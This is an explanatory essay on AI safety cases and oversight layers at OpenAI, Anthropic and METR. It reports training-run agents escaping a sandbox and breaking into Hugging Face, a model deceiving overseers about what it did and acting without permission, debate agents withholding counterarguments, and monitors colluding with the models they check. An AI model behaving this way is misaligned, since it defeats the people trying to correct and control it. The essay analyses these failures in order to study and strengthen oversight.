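The company with the database agent could write a small safety case. Its main claim might be that the agent will not permanently destroy customer records. The argument is that an engineer has to approve every deletion, and that the company can restore anything she approves by mistake. As evidence, the company might report that engineers rejected 45 of 50 faulty deletions it had planted, and that three trial restorations worked. A defeater is a condition that would make the argument fail. Two possible defeaters here are that the agent's credentials also let it delete the backups, and that the planted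 deletions were easier to spot than real ones.

Adding a second check that can stop an output lowers the risk, but each extra claim a safety case depends on gives it another way to fail. If a case needs four independent claims and the company is 90 per cent sure of each, it should be about 66 per cent sure that all four hold. A separate argument for the same conclusion can raise its confidence. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest combining an argument from how a model was trained with tests of its behaviour and evidence from its internals. They think several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws.

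In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that alignment safety cases depart from established practice and neglect much of a system's life. This neglect matters because a safety case can go out of date. For example, the database agent's case no longer holds once someone gives the agent new credentials.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote their sketch for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and they then reset the datacentre. They have trained it through debate, and they must defend four claims:

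1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays the game this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because developers keep training the agent on debates about its work.
4. The setting can tolerate that share of errors.

Human judgement enters mainly through the second claim. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges settles the last point of a debate, so the developer has to show that people's verdicts contain little systematic error and that the model reproduces those verdicts faithfully.

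To support the first point, the developer could hold trial debates in mathematics and compare people's verdicts with known answers. One defeater is that people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly on questions nobody can verify. Another is that nobody knows how low the error has to be. The second point fails if the judge model deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging. Tests might show that the judge is incapable of this, but that evidence may not be available for a very capable judge. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

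An argument that uses one term in two senses can also mislead a judge. A judge who sees only the final point of dispute would not notice the switch, and prover-estimator debate, the protocol considered in the sketch, does not prevent it. People reduce these problems in advance by choosing which questions to ask, and the sketch excludes those that involve value judgements.

The first claim needs a different kind of evidence. An agent might avoid trying a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, and judges who read the debates would not see what the agent had left out. Buhl and colleagues say there is no method for ruling this out, which they call a major gap, and they strongly expect that filling it will take new white-box techniques. Interpretability would then have to support a claim that human judges cannot check.

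For the third claim, the agent's actions go through further debates, and developers use a finished paper only if it passes several rounds. As with Zhang and colleagues' repeated checks, extra rounds increase the number of sound papers rejected and do not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

For the fourth claim, the developer has to assume that all remaining errors are harmful and work together. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and one in 1,000 is bad, that means ten harmful actions, and the claim holds only if it would take more than ten to cause unacceptable harm. It therefore fails wherever a single action could be disastrous, and Buhl and colleagues restrict the main sketch to settings where no single action could be. Even there, they do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

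### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage and rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

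Under the guidelines, developers use AI agents and manual review to clean up training data, so that models are not rewarded for cheating. They have models from the current training run attack their sandboxes to find weaknesses. They also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, which would help investigators like those who found disguised commands after the Hugging Face intrusion.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to people, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders found the agents' message board and let the test continue. The new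 rule would call for a pause if somebody classed the board as such a violation.

By October, OpenAI had tuned the first layer to catch as much as possible and accepted more false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5 per cent of the activity this layer passes also goes to the next layer, an AI reviewer. This sample would miss a single event 19 times in 20, but it is much better at revealing repeated behaviour. If the first layer misses all 60 instances of a behaviour, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent skip the first layer, so the AI reviewer sees all of that activity.

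OpenAI replayed the record of the July intrusion through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about the attack when they built the system, and a replay can't show how the security team would have responded to the alert.

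A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring layer caught the network layer's failure because the faulty setting did not affect the monitoring.

OpenAI's other layers are less independent of one another. The AI reviewer and the automated investigators both read the model's reasoning, so both lose information if that reasoning becomes harder to follow, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding software once the model has wider access. The case for wide release therefore depends heavily on alignment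 tests, and could be weaker if the model recognises those tests.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out eight claims about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In outline, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and blocking would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

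Anthropic bases its conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how the current models were trained, and an assessment of the finished models. It rates hidden misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these lines and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. The combined conclusion is stronger than any single line supports, which is justified only if the lines would fail for different reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the assessment of the current models, and also the evidence from earlier models if they had recognised similar tests.

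If a model is misaligned, Anthropic relies on automated monitors that read records after the model acts. It also uses measures that can block an action beforehand, including sandboxes, classifiers, reviews of code changes and protection of the model's weights. Anthropic calls it "likely" that these layers would prevent a catastrophe that starts inside the company if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is pervasive and hidden.

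A layer can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks and revised its earlier risk rating as a result. In the arithmetic above, such a gap would leave only the human reviewer to catch the harmful outputs, and she would miss them too if she saw only what the tool flagged. The post also reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

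### What outside reviewers disputed

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, reviews these reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after seeing the company's comments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

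The two organisations differed more over AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticised the use of staff surveys as evidence, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that research could speed up substantially before AI systems automated it fully.

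More monitoring would not settle these objections, because they concern what should count as a warning and what evidence could show it. A company can agree with its reviewers that today's risk is low and still set its warning threshold too high. An outside reviewer is useful here because crossing a threshold could bring the company burdensome new obligations, which gives it an interest in how these questions are answered.

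### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who reads only the company's report can test its reasoning but can't easily discover what it leaves out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. On a smaller scale, a researcher had already spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software, with access to internal systems, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

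Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes one case of such access, in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders have to take much of that conclusion on trust. METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

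SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic chooses to allow. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, embedded evaluators gain knowledge but little causal power, because they can report a problem but the company decides whether to stop.

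Anthropic has said that six METR staff will have this access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The volume of records supports his claim, since six people would need more than a decade to read the transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged after its security incidents. Random sampling would not have helped either. If each of the four known incidents filled one transcript among the 481 million searched, a sample of 100,000 would have had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of them.

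Evaluators could use their time better by inserting records of invented incidents and checking how many the company's monitors find. The evaluators' presence may also make staff look harder, as the discovery of Anthropic's fourth incident suggests. These are good reasons to have embedded evaluators, though they have much less independence and authority than bank examiners.

### Overseers that share blind spots with the models they check

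Only automated overseers can read records on this scale. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) argues that oversight can keep pace with AI systems if developers train specialised agents on large amounts of safety-relevant data. Her organisation, Transluce, builds a tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as "sycophancy", into a detailed rubric for judging whether a transcript shows that behaviour. Other agents then search for situations that trigger it. One found a simulated conversation in which a model encouraged a severely depressed user to injure himself. Such behaviour is so rare that people might test a model for months without seeing it.

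The main objection to AI overseers is that they may fail on the same cases as the models they check. Suppose two tools each miss 10 per cent of harmful outputs but, because their training data is similar, the second also misses 60 per cent of what the first misses. Together they let through 6 per cent. If the first tool were instead paired with a human reviewer who misses 30 per cent, independently of the tool, only 3 per cent would get through, so the human would be the better addition despite being less accurate.

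In practice, people's errors may overlap more with a tool's. In Shi and colleagues' data, a model's errors overlapped less with people's than with another model's, but Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the company's classifier had missed. Adding a human check for its independence is worthwhile only if the person has the time and knowledge to notice what the tool missed.

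Two models can also fail together through collusion, not just shared ignorance. Davies and Bearman list collusion between a monitor and the model it watches among the documented ways monitoring fails, and Buhl and colleagues have the same worry about their simulated judge. Using a monitor from another developer might reduce shared ignorance, but it would not rule out collusion. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may well catch mistakes in the argument but can't count as an independent check on whether Claude is misaligned.

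### What is left for people

Even if AI systems do most of the reading, people still have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that a model could score well on a refusal test by declining every question about suicide, and so fail to direct someone in crisis to help. An automated grader that applied this standard correctly would reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic therefore recommends that subject experts help define an appropriate response, and that developers check AI graders against human experts.

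Experts can make that check on a sample. If an expert marks 300 randomly chosen transcripts, including ones that the grader passed, and finds that the grader judged them all correctly, the grader's error rate is probably below 1 per cent. Where the expert and the grader disagree, somebody has to find out which was right. The rubric may be at fault, in which case correcting the grade on one transcript would leave the same mistake in thousands of others.

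Automated research needs the same supervision. People chose the problem and the measure of success for the Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong generalisation at Anthropic. The agents' gains vanished in production, but anyone who saw only their score might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Buhl and colleagues argue that people need to understand alignment better, partly so that they can judge solutions AI systems propose.

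People also still decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests had found a fault and people acted on it, which did not happen with the GPT-4o update in 2025. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision will be harder when users like a model that fails its safety tests.
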